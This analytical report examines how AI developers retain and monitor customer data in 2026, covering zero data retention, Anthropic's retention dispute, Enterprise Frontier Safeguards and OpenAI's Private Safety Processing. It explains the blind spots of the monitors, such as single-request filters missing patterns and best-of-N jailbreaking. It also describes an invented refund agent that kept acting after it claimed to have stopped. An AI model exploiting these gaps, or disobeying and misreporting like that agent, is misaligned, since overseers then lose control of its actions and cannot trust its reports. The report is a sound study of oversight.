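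Habit may matter as much as law. People who spent years leaving screenshots out of their articles have learned to describe faults in words, and editors used to asking for the developer's permission may keep doing so. Hospitals, like the bank, may also be reluctant to embarrass a developer while they wait for a fix. Epic asks users to tell it about publications in advance, as a courtesy. ONC's guide bars retaliation against people who make protected reports, but a hospital would find it hard to prove that a slow support response was retaliation.

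Reporting can also create legal risk for the hospital. One expert, Victoroff, told Relias Media that users who repeatedly raise concerns about errors but keep using the system may add to their own liability. The rule prevents developers from punishing a report, but it does not stop a patient's lawyer from using the report as evidence that the hospital knew of the danger. Aviation reduces a similar fear by letting pilots report in confidence.

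The screenshot study measures only a small part of what the rule was meant to change. It did not count reports to government agencies, which receive the strongest protection, or warnings between hospitals. An article can also describe a fault well without a picture. The study also left little time for an effect to appear, because enforcement began only in 2021, old clauses remained until contracts were renewed, and research takes years to reach a journal. It compared articles from before and after the rule, with no control group of similar articles that the rule did not affect, so some other change could have hidden a modest improvement. The study is good evidence that the rule had not quickly changed how researchers publish, but weak evidence about its effect on safety reporting in general.

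### An outside test of a proprietary model

A screenshot can show that a screen is badly designed, but to show that a model's predictions are usually wrong, someone has to compare many of them with what happened to the patients. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) did this for Epic's sepsis model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. The model repeatedly calculated a risk score from each patient's record. Hundreds of US hospitals used it, but there was little public, independent evidence of its accuracy.

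The team worked at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system and an Epic customer. It checked the model's scores for 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 against which patients developed sepsis. The standard measure for such a model is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documentation, and the Michigan team found 0.63.

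At an alert level within the range that Epic recommended, its sepsis model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of the total. Sepsis developed in 2,552 stays, and the model flagged only 843 of them. It missed two thirds of the cases, and about seven of every eight stays it flagged did not involve sepsis.

Epic objected that the team had not tuned the model to the hospital, as customers should before using it. One kind of tuning, choosing a different alert level, would trade missed cases against false alarms but would not change the 0.63, which covers all possible levels. Retraining the model on the hospital's own patients might have raised that figure. The study also covered only one health system, and the model may have worked better elsewhere. But a hospital that had relied on Epic's figures and used the model unchanged could have been badly misled.

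To measure how often the model was right, the Michigan researchers needed its scores and reliable records of what happened to the patients. They did not need to know how it worked. A developer can therefore keep its algorithm secret and still face an independent check, if the people who hold the outcome records are allowed to test the model and publish the result. An unaffiliated researcher could not have done the study without a hospital's cooperation. Measuring accuracy also does not explain why a model fails. Epic's 2021 policy lists machine learning and the logic of risk scores among the trade secrets that users should remove from anything they publish.

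The figures describe an old version of the model. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled it and adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis. Epic now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before use. STAT also reported that the new version relied less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. Using that input had been a weakness, because a model that relies on a doctor's order adds little to what the doctor already suspects. In 2024 another Michigan team tested the original model using scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a common test for infection, and found it little better than chance.

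Federal rules later required developers of certified software to disclose information about their predictive tools, but ONC is withdrawing much of this requirement. Its final rule of October 2026, which takes effect on 28 December, removes the requirement for model cards, which are standard summaries of how a developer built and tested a model, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). It also removes the risk management requirements for predictive tools. Developers had told ONC that most clinicians did not engage with the information. That may well be true, but the staff who choose and check a hospital's models have more use for it. Hospitals that want the information will have to negotiate for it, and The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward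 Course* (2026) advises them to review their licence agreements.

The 2020 rule on communications appears to have survived. Its text in the August 2026 edition of the eCFR had not changed since November 2020, and legal summaries of the October rule list no cuts to it. Hospitals will therefore keep the right to talk about a predictive tool, even though developers will have less duty to tell them about it from the end of December.

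### How far this applies to general AI models

OpenAI and Anthropic give customers control of the model's responses, so a bank can publish what its agent wrote, whereas a hospital in 2015 could not safely publish screenshots of its software. The hospitals' experience is more relevant to what happens after a restriction is lifted. Even if OpenAI dropped its ban on public statements, the bank's lawyer might still hold back a fault report out of caution. A developer that wanted such reports would do well to publish examples of what customers may disclose and to answer questions about unclear cases by a fixed date.

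The American rule could not be applied to AI unchanged, because its boundary between what users see and what they do not would leave out more of the relevant evidence. A user can see on the screen that a record system has cut off the name of a drug, but when an AI agent ignores an instruction, the screen shows only the result and not the cause. Because the same model may behave correctly on the next attempt, outsiders would also need logs from many runs to judge how serious the fault is, and those logs contain much more confidential material than a screenshot.

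There is also no comparable way to enforce such a rule on AI vendors. ONC could insist on changes because health software developers needed its certificate, and by 2024, according to The Legal 500, 99% of hospitals had a certified system. But an American bank can buy a general AI model that no federal office has certified. Large public buyers could demand the same freedom to report, but the federal government's published versions of the OpenAI and Anthropic terms kept broad definitions of confidential information.

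Michigan's method transfers best to narrow tasks with a known right answer. The bank can check each refund against its own rules and calculate how often the agent was wrong, without access to the model's internals. The quality of legal advice or a long research report is much harder to measure, because experts may disagree about the correct answer. Speed is also a problem. The Michigan patients were in hospital in 2018 and 2019, and the results appeared in June 2021. A developer of general models may replace a model several times in that period, so a user organisation would have to repeat the test on each new version and publish the results while customers were still using it.

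## Zero data retention and what it hides from the developer

Many banks, hospitals and law firms also withhold information from AI developers by using models under zero data retention (ZDR). The developer keeps no copy of prompts and responses after processing a request, so it cannot later review what its model did. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI concluded that this could hide serious misuse of their most capable models. Anthropic refused ZDR for those models, but partly gave way to its customers within three months.

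### What the developer keeps and what it discards

When an organisation buys directly from OpenAI, the company records prompts and responses in abuse monitoring logs, which help it enforce its usage rules. It keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs can also hold metadata derived from the text, such as results from classifiers that automatically sort requests into categories of harm. OpenAI separately stores the data some features need, such as a saved conversation that the customer wants to continue later.

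Software does most of the review of retained conversations. According to *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic's help page about its most capable models, none of the company's staff can read these conversations by default. If an automatic system flags a conversation as potentially harmful, a small set of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Human review helps because filters make mistakes. For example, a filter can mistake a security engineer testing her own company's network for an attacker, and a reviewer can correct the error by reading the rest of the conversation.

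OpenAI offers two arrangements under which it keeps less data. Customers need its approval for either one and then become responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's policies.

| Arrangement | Abuse monitoring logs | Data stored for features |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Prompts, responses and derived metadata, usually for up to 30 days | For a set period or until the customer deletes it, depending on the feature |
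| Modified Abuse Monitoring | No prompts or responses, with rare exceptions for images and files | As in the standard arrangement |
| ZDR | No prompts or responses, with the same exceptions | Little or nothing for features that can work without storage; other features still store data |

Even under zero data retention, the developer's computers have to process the text to answer it. Automatic filters check each request, and OpenAI can learn that a request fell into a harmful category without keeping the request. OpenAI promises in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its staff cannot review the content and that the company keeps none of it afterwards.

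Zero data retention (ZDR) has several exceptions. If a filter flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material. To avoid repeating work, OpenAI may hold encrypted data computed from a prompt for up to 24 hours, and one mode for long tasks stores the response on disk for about ten minutes. Anything an agent sends to another company's service falls under that company's rules. OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's ZDR for particular models, after written notice, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its filters flag and have people read it.

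ZDR removes only the developer's copy. Under a ZDR contract, the bank in the invented example could still keep a full record of its refund agent. But if the bank had not switched on recording, there would be no copy of the failed run's text. If the developer later discovered a similar fault in its model, it could not search old traffic to find out which customers the fault had already affected.

### Why checking one request at a time is not enough

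Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Security staff ask all of these questions for legitimate reasons, but together they might be preparation for a break-in, and a filter that judges each conversation alone cannot detect the combination.

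Invented figures show how much difference combining requests can make. Suppose the odds that an account is misbehaving are 1 to 10,000 before anyone looks at its requests, and that a certain kind of request is twice as likely under misbehaviour as under normal use. By Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, each such request doubles the odds. After *n* requests the odds are 2ⁿ to 10,000, and the probability of misbehaviour is 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 10,000).

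| Related requests | Odds of misbehaviour | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 10,000 | about 0.02% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 10,000 | about 9% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 to 10,000 | about 99% |

A filter that raised an alarm at every request of this kind would be wrong 5,000 times for each time it was right, producing more false alarms than any team of reviewers could check. If it waited until a user had made ten such requests, about one alarm in eleven would be genuine, which is a reasonable workload if the harm is serious. After twenty, nearly all would be genuine. Each request provides the same weak evidence, but a developer that deletes the text after every request can't combine that evidence and starts again from odds of 1 to 10,000 each time.

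This calculation assumes that the requests are independent pieces of evidence, meaning that once we know whether an account is misbehaving, one suspicious request makes the next no more or less likely. Real requests rarely meet this condition. A hospital's security team might ask twenty such questions in an afternoon as part of a single authorised test, and that test explains all twenty. If the first request doubles the odds but each later one multiplies them by only 1.2, twenty requests bring the probability to about 0.6%. If the later requests add nothing, the probability stays at 0.02%. The starting odds also matter. If they were 1 to a million, twenty independent requests that each doubled the odds would bring the probability to about 51%.

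A long window of data doesn't produce certainty, and a developer that treated twenty related requests as twenty independent clues would accuse many innocent customers. But sometimes the repetition itself is evidence. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. A filter may find little wrong with any single variation, but very few people send hundreds of them for an innocent reason.

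Keeping only a running score for each account is not an adequate substitute for storing text, because the meaning of a request can depend on earlier ones. A question about remote access, for example, means something different after a question about a weakness in the same software, so the filter needs the earlier text or a good summary of it. Without the text, the developer also cannot recalculate the score after learning of a new method of attack. Attackers also spread their work over several accounts, which a separate score for each account would miss. A filter that checks single requests still receives some history, because an agent's request often includes the earlier part of its conversation, but it does not receive text from other sessions or accounts.

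Malfunctions can have the same structure as attacks. OpenAI lists an agent "continuing to act after being told to stop" among the risks that develop over a long task, and this is what happened at the invented bank. If the developer had kept the text, it could have checked whether the model or the payment system was at fault, but only if it had known there was a problem. Its abuse filters would probably not have flagged the refunds.

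### The dispute of June to September 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards. Anthropic designated both as Covered Models, its term for models whose capabilities create elevated risk if misused. The June version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* required every platform offering these models to retain prompts and responses for at least 30 days, and stated that zero data retention was not available.

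Few customers had to change anything. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their text, and organisations with ZDR could keep using older Claude models under their existing terms. Organisations that wanted the new models could not opt out of the retention rule. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) pointed out that the rule overrode ZDR agreements customers had already negotiated.

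Anthropic's main reason was that its classifiers can detect large operations, such as state espionage or data extortion, only by comparing many requests. It also wanted to find new kinds of attack and reduce false alarms. It promised to use the retained text only for safety and not to train models on it. Anthropic did not always receive the text, because on Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud platform the retained data stayed with the cloud company.

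Anthropic's new data retention policies drew immediate objections. Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention* (2026) relayed a report by The Verge, based on unnamed sources, that Microsoft had restricted its employees' use of the model. According to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, Microsoft worried that customer data or company information might become accessible to a rival if Anthropic's systems flagged it. The two companies are business partners, so the restriction was unlikely to come from general hostility to Anthropic's models.

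The rule also affected organisations that had never dealt with Anthropic. Forrester warned that any software supplier could start using the new model overnight, before its customers had assessed it. On the day of the release, GitHub (2026), the Microsoft-owned service for programmers, added Fable 5 to its Copilot assistant and told users that Fable 5, unlike Copilot's other Claude models, required data retention.

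In a risk report that SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) dates to 14 August, Anthropic predicted that its data retention rule would be unpopular. It wrote that the rule would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as Axios quoted it, but called retention essential for detecting attacks that span many requests. A company has little to gain from exaggerating a commercial risk to itself, so the passage is fairly good evidence that Anthropic believed its safety argument, though not that the argument was right.

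Five days later OpenAI announced that it would not do the same. It agreed that single-request checks were no longer enough, but it was testing a system to look for patterns across requests that would let it keep ZDR. Anthropic staff soon confirmed that their company was building something similar. The Stack quoted one of them, Sholto Douglas, as saying that anomalous activity is much easier to detect "over hours or days of behaviour".

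On 1 September Anthropic announced the replacement in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Automated systems would scan the data in storage that the customer controls. Until this was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Anthropic had consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important to the financial system.

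*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported the temporary exemption as a reversal after pushback from businesses. The headline overstates the change, because 30-day retention remained the default for the covered models. The November version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the exemption to eligible customers' own internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it. *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Metz) reports that the replacement, which Anthropic began releasing in late November, still requires 30 days of data to be kept but lets the customer hold it.

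Still, for nearly three months Anthropic allowed some customers the arrangement it had called a danger in August. Perhaps it judged that established banks and hospitals were unlikely to attack anyone, or that its filters on single requests would be enough for a short time. Perhaps it needed to keep their business. The announcement does not make the reason clear. It also gives no count of the attacks that retention had exposed and single-request checks had missed, so outsiders cannot estimate how much the June rule improved safety or how much the exemption reduced it.

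Some customers remained distrustful after Anthropic's concession. On 14 September, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* summarised a report by The Information that several large customers had limited which models their employees could use and for which tasks. These customers feared that developers might train models on their intellectual property. OpenAI and Anthropic replied that they do not train on business customers' data by default.

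### The user organisations' case

Customers generally accepted that monitoring was useful, according to Anthropic. Their objections were about who would hold the text and who might read it.

Law firms perhaps have the clearest case for zero data retention. In many countries a client's confidential communications with a lawyer are privileged, so an opponent cannot obtain them for use in court. Privilege can be lost if outsiders see the material. Courts often make allowances for a firm's service providers, but a reviewer at an AI company who reads a flagged conversation for the company's own safety purposes is a less familiar situation, and no client wants to test it. Flagged conversations may also be the most sensitive, such as a defence lawyer's questions about how her client allegedly broke into a network.

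Patients' records raise a similar problem, because patients agreed to be treated by a hospital, not to have an AI developer store their information. Drug companies handle reports of suspected side effects, and strict rules limit which of their employees may see them. Banks and their advisers hold information that could move share prices, such as unpublished results or a planned merger. They have to control who knows it, since anyone who does could trade on it or tip off somebody else. A reviewer at the developer is one more person who could do so, and someone the bank did not choose or train.

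The law does not always forbid retention, however. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a lawful purpose, a suitable contract and a limit on how long anyone keeps personal data, and keeping data for 30 days for security monitoring could meet those conditions in many cases. Willing therefore overstated the point in writing that storing proprietary data violates the regulation. In the United States, OpenAI has a contract addendum for health organisations under which some of its services may process patients' information even when it retains data. For many organisations, retention is lawful but requires substantial legal work and a supervisor or auditor who accepts the result.

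Contracts with the organisation's own clients add to that work. Before a bank or software company lets a new supplier store client data, it may have to notify all its customers and amend their contracts, and it needs internal approval for how the supplier stores and audits the data. A firm that has promised its clients that no AI company will keep their documents must ask each client to release it from that promise, however good Anthropic's security policy is. Some will refuse, and the firm must then keep their work away from the new model or not use the model at all.

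The length of storage is another concern. CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure* noted that Anthropic's two-year hold on flagged content could apply here too, and because filters produce false alarms, the hold could catch an innocent customer's text. A hacker could also steal any additional copy, or a court could order the developer to hand it over. Forrester observed that the 30-day window matched a voluntary US framework for sharing new models with the government before release, and concluded that safety monitoring and possible government visibility were now "adjacent concepts". The match is weak evidence that officials could see customers' prompts, since giving them a model does not give them the prompts, but a foreign bank might see the risk differently from an American one.

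Some of the distrust concerns the data that remains after the text is gone. Both developers collect metadata from business customers, and Tom's Hardware found it hard to establish what this metadata contains. OpenAI says it uses the metadata to understand how people use its services, and Anthropic says its data is aggregated and anonymised, but neither explanation lists the fields recorded. Even request counts can reveal sensitive information. If a bank's mergers team sends ten times its usual number of requests in one week, an observer who knows which team the account belongs to could guess that a deal is near. Willing advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" covers logs, metadata and safety signals, which are short automated alerts that contain no prompt or response text. A developer could answer by publishing a list of every field it keeps, with little harm to its safety work.

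Finally, the June rule showed customers that a developer could refuse to apply a negotiated promise to its next model. They could still use the old model, so Anthropic could say it had taken nothing away. But a company that had built its products expecting regular upgrades under ZDR now had reason to doubt the next promise too.

Better security would answer some of these objections. Encryption reduces the danger of theft, and a tamper-proof access log discourages reviewers from browsing. Neither helps when only the organisation's own cleared staff may read the material, so customers asked for a system that lets their own people review the alerts.

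### What retention does for outside monitors

Outside monitors cannot read the text even when a developer retains it. A regulator, an incident database or a university researcher can no more read Anthropic's 30 days of logs than they could read a bank's. They learn more only if the developer finds something and decides to publish it. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and other credentials between sessions. Such reports are valuable, but the developer selects the cases.

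An authority with legal powers can also demand a retained copy as evidence. Thirty days is a short time for this purpose, because a customer may complain about an AI system's decision months after the event. The user organisation's own records, if it keeps any, are likely to last longer.

Retention by the developer can reduce what outsiders learn. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI models on abstract reasoning puzzles, keeps part of its test set private because a model that had seen the puzzles in training could score well without being able to reason. It therefore requires ZDR from every developer whose models it tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Fable 5 came out, the foundation declined to run its verified tests and said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. The rule that let Anthropic keep records of its model's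 use for longer thus delayed an independent measurement of the model's abilities. Anthropic's temporary exemption does not clearly solve this, since an outside test is hard to describe as a customer's internal business application.

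## Automated scanning with review by the user organisation's own staff

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and OpenAI introduced Private Safety Processing (PSP). Both systems search for patterns across many requests without showing the text to the developer's staff. When the software finds something suspicious, the user organisation's own employees investigate. Both systems are for approved business customers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, PSP does not extend to consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero data retention.

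Banks played a large part in designing EFS. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reports that eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, worked on it with Anthropic for months. Scott DePasquale, the group's chief executive, said they wanted to settle who holds the data, who holds the encryption keys, what automated review can access, and when a person may look. Outside monitors also care what the developer learns and whether anyone passes it on.

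### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

The customer first sets up storage in its own cloud account. When one of its employees or agents sends a request, the model answers as usual, and Anthropic's existing filters still check that request individually. The system then writes a record to the customer's storage and promptly deletes the temporary copy. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's documentation, a record may include the prompt, the response and the model's reasoning.

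The 30-day storage rule remains. As Metz reported, the only change is that customers may keep the text in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic describes EFS as compatible with ZDR because Anthropic itself keeps no copy.

The customer also holds the encryption keys, but the vendor uses them too. According to Anthropic's help page on customer-managed keys, the customer creates a key with its cloud company, Anthropic encrypts data with it, and the cloud company's audit log records every use. That page covers chats, projects and files, but scanning must work in a similar way, because software cannot find patterns in text it cannot decrypt. The customer can therefore see when someone used its key, and can presumably withdraw the key, but the log does not show what the scanner concluded from the text.

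Anthropic supplies the scanning software. If the customer buys Claude through Amazon or Google, the cloud company operates the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment, according to Help Net Security. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most capable models, told Metz that the software would run "occasional 15-minute scans". He did not say how many scans would run per day or week.

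The scans look for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and for signs that someone has stolen an organisation's login details. Each of the thief's requests, on its own, may look like an employee's ordinary work. EFS can also help detect agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a software weakness to get into an internal database.

A suspicious pattern produces an alert record that Anthropic calls a Safety Case. (In engineering, the term usually means a structured argument that a system is safe.) Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, lists the record's contents as the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The record contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can collect it from the cloud storage or through an interface that feeds the team's existing security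 alert software.

The team then reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. On Anthropic's own platform, it has seven calendar days to do so. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read the text. According to Exame, the customer's staff cannot read the stored records directly either, because the system saves them in a protected format. Neither Exame nor Abdullahi explains how a reviewer gets from an identifier to the conversation. The most likely route is through the customer's own logs. If so, a customer that never switched on logging could receive an alert about a conversation that none of its employees can open.

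There may be good reasons for the protected format. Competitors would like to copy a model's reasoning, and an employee misusing the system would find it hard to falsify a record he cannot read.

### What changed between September and November

Anthropic announced EFS on 1 September and opened a public beta to eligible customers on 23 November. In between, it filled in several details and narrowed the range of products.

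| Subject | September announcement | November beta |
|---|---|---|
| Period of data | A "rolling window" of unstated length | 30 days of storage |
| Who receives alerts | The customer | The customer and Anthropic |
| What the customer must do | Nothing stated beyond reviewing alerts | Review the transcripts and report back |
| Customer's storage | Amazon, Google or Microsoft | Amazon or Google |
| Where customers can use it | Anthropic's developer platform, Claude Code, Claude Enterprise, and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft platforms | Anthropic's developer platform and the Amazon and Google platforms, with Microsoft's to follow |

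The most important difference is what Anthropic receives. In September Anthropic wrote that flags would "go directly to the customer" and that its employees would not need to review them. It did not mention an alert to Anthropic or a duty to reply. In November Turow told Metz that Anthropic would also get an alert, without access to the related text, and Abdullahi reported that Anthropic also receives monitoring metadata.

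These later details come from an interview and from press accounts of the beta. The November version of *Covered Models* describes EFS only briefly and does not list the fields Anthropic receives or the contents of the customer's reply. A reply could be one word, such as "authorised", or a full account of what the agent did, and the value of EFS to Anthropic depends heavily on which it is. It is also unclear whether Anthropic gets alerts about customers of Amazon and Google, since all the data is supposed to stay in the cloud company's environment.

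The beta covers customers' requests through Anthropic's main programming interface, in a workspace set up for EFS. It does not cover uploaded files, results of bulk jobs, the temporary environments where Claude runs code, or sessions of Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic stores the agent's work for the customer. An organisation that needs this protection for an agent must therefore build and run more of the agent itself. The beta also excludes workspaces in Anthropic's mode for health data under HIPAA, a US privacy law, so many hospitals cannot yet use it for patients' records.

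AWS offers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 only until 31 December 2026 to organisations eligible for EFS. That is 38 days after the beta opened, so they have little time to decide whether to move to their own storage. If they don't, Amazon's 30-day retention and staff review of flagged text will apply to them too after that date. Google Cloud also keeps prompts and responses for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for up to 30 days.

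### How Private Safety Processing works

When OpenAI previewed PSP on 19 August, it described two places to store the text. Customers with ZDR keep it on infrastructure they control. OpenAI was also developing an option to store it on OpenAI's own computers, encrypted with a key that only the customer controls. OpenAI wrote that its staff would have no copy of that key and so could not read the text.

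Under both options, automated systems compare related requests. OpenAI has given no scanning schedule in its preview or its guide to data controls. When the software detects a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details about false alarms. OpenAI had written only that customers could investigate with their own records and choose to share information to appeal, explain legitimate work or support an investigation. The exception for images of possible child sexual abuse is the same as under ordinary ZDR.

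In its preview, OpenAI promised a technical white paper and the start of a rollout in September. By late November, its guide to data controls listed two versions of PSP and referred to a setup guide and to Appendix A of the white paper, so OpenAI had evidently written the paper and opened the system to some customers. The guide gives no launch date or number of users, so outsiders cannot tell how widely organisations have adopted PSP.

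The two versions differ more than the preview suggested. In "ZDR with Private Safety Processing", customers must set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements. "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing", previously called Eyes Off, appears to have grown out of the option to store text with OpenAI. OpenAI reserves the right to move specific customers to this version by declaring a model ineligible for ZDR, with advance written notice. OpenAI then keeps their text in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and excludes the text from human review "unless required by applicable law".

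The guide doesn't state who holds the keys to these logs. If only the customer held them, as the preview promised, OpenAI could not carry out a review the law required. The exception might cover only the images that OpenAI's filters set aside, or it might mean OpenAI can access the text in some cases. A bank's lawyer would want this clarified before the bank relied on the arrangement.

Under Private Retention, OpenAI's software may also scan less of the traffic. For one of its interfaces, which follows the same Private Retention policy as its main one, OpenAI writes that it may retain flagged content and a sample of requests, but it does not publish the size of the sample. In the earlier calculation, twenty suspicious requests raised the probability of misbehaviour to about 99%. If OpenAI kept one unflagged request in ten, its software would scan about two of the twenty, and the probability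 would be about 0.04%. The filters for single requests might catch some of the others, but the new system is meant to find patterns that those filters miss.

### Private inference

ZDR and PSP both leave the text readable on the developer's computers while the model processes it. OpenAI is testing private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from the company even during processing. Metz describes this as an alpha test, which usually means an early trial with a few users.

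Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-protecting infrastructure, Private Stack, discussed the technology behind such systems in a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*. In confidential computing, a processor runs a program in a sealed part of its memory that the computer's operator cannot inspect. The customer can check this through remote attestation, in which the processor produces a signed fingerprint of the program it is running. The customer sends its data only if the fingerprint matches the approved version. The sealed memory can hold a safety filter as well as the model, so the filter could read the text and release only a category and a severity.

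Tetali argued that these methods give stronger guarantees than a written policy, because others can verify them. He also listed unsolved problems, including updates, appeals and incidents. Attackers often change their methods, so a developer needs to keep updating its filters, and each update changes the fingerprint that customers approved. An appeal is difficult if nobody at the developer can open the disputed conversation. If the model malfunctions inside the seal, its engineers can't see what happened unless the customer kept the text and sends it to them.

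Attestation could still help outside monitors. An evaluator could inspect a scanning program once, under a confidentiality agreement, and publish its fingerprint. Customers could then confirm that the developer was running that program, without the evaluator needing to see their data. A matching fingerprint would prove only which program was running, so the evaluator would also have to test how well the program detected misuse.

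### Who sees what

The table compares the arrangements for an organisation that buys directly from the developer. The EFS entries apply to a customer that has chosen its own storage, its own keys and fully automated review, each of which is optional under Anthropic's September announcement.

| Arrangement | Where the text is | Who controls the keys | Whose staff may read it | What the developer receives |
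|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard retention | With the developer, usually for 30 days | The developer, unless the customer arranges its own | The user organisation's; the developer's approved reviewers if a filter flags it | The text, and the results of its checks |
| ZDR | In the user organisation's own records, if it keeps any | The user organisation | The user organisation's | The results of checks on single requests |
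| EFS | In the user organisation's cloud account for 30 days | The user organisation | The user organisation's, probably through its own logs | An alert, monitoring metadata and the user organisation's reply |
| PSP with customer storage | On infrastructure that the user organisation controls | The user organisation | The user organisation's | The category and severity of alerts |
| PSP with OpenAI storage | With OpenAI, encrypted | The user organisation, according to the August preview | The user organisation's, from its own records; OpenAI's if the law requires it | The category and severity of alerts |

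In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report from August, Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, argued that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the developer to hold only the alert. Since November, his description of OpenAI's approach has also fitted Anthropic's new system, EFS. Anthropic still asks EFS customers to report their findings, whereas OpenAI lets customers decide whether to send anything.

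The newsletter article *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* argues that anyone who sends private data to an AI service deserves to know where the company stores it, how long it keeps it and what it does with it. The answers protect the user organisation, but they don't cover who is told about a fault. Under every arrangement in the table, an outside monitor is told nothing by default.

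### The bank's agent under both systems

Suppose the bank's refund agent, which kept issuing refunds after it claimed to have stopped, runs on a covered Claude model that the bank buys through Amazon with EFS. The system has written the whole exchange to the bank's own storage.

A scan may well find nothing wrong, because Anthropic's published examples of misbehaving agents involve break-ins, while these were small refunds that the agent made with a tool it had permission to use. The bank's staff already know about the problem and want to find the cause. The evidence is in the bank's own cloud account, but staff apparently can't read it directly, so they depend on a separate log that the bank keeps. If nobody switched that log on, the bank is storing a full record of the failure that its staff can't use, and it may delete the record after 30 days.

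If a scan flags the session, the bank's security team receives a Safety Case with a category and a transcript identifier. A reviewer finds the conversation in the bank's log, confirms that the agent ignored an instruction and reports this to Anthropic. Anthropic then knows that something went wrong at one bank, but still can't tell whether the model, the bank's code or the payment system was at fault.

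Anthropic would learn more if other customers sent similar alerts. A dozen confirmed cases in the same category, all after the release of a new model, would give its engineers a reason to test that model on long tasks. Under ordinary ZDR they would have only the results of single-request checks, which would probably miss a refund agent that kept working. EFS could therefore improve the detection of common faults even though each report contains very little, provided the scanner has a category for them.

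With an OpenAI model and PSP, an alert seems more likely, because OpenAI listed this kind of failure among the risks that develop over a long task. The bank would receive the full alert, and OpenAI would receive a category and a severity. OpenAI uses that signal to decide on enforcement, which makes sense against an attacker but does not repair a model.

The appeals process has the same limitation. A customer that OpenAI wrongly accuses of hacking has a strong reason to send the transcript to clear its name. A bank whose agent malfunctioned faces no accusation, and its legal department still worries about clients' data and public embarrassment. OpenAI is therefore more likely to see transcripts of false alarms than of real malfunctions.

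### When the reviewer works for the organisation under suspicion

How far a developer can trust a customer's review depends on who caused the problem. If a criminal has stolen the bank's credentials, the bank and Anthropic both want to stop him, and the bank's security team is better placed to do it because it can ask employees whether they sent the requests. If an employee is misusing the system, the bank will usually want to know, though it may prefer to dismiss him without telling anyone outside. If managers ordered the misuse, the reviewer has to report the people she works for. Other industries have long experience with staff in that position, which can help developers judge how far to rely on such reviewers.

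Anthropic has some protection if a customer replies dishonestly. It gets its own alert, so the customer cannot hide that the software found something, and its real-time filters and usage rules still apply. It also chooses which organisations are eligible, and the large banks that helped to design EFS are unlikely to be planning a cyberattack. A security team that lies also leaves evidence in the bank's records, which a court could later order the bank to produce.

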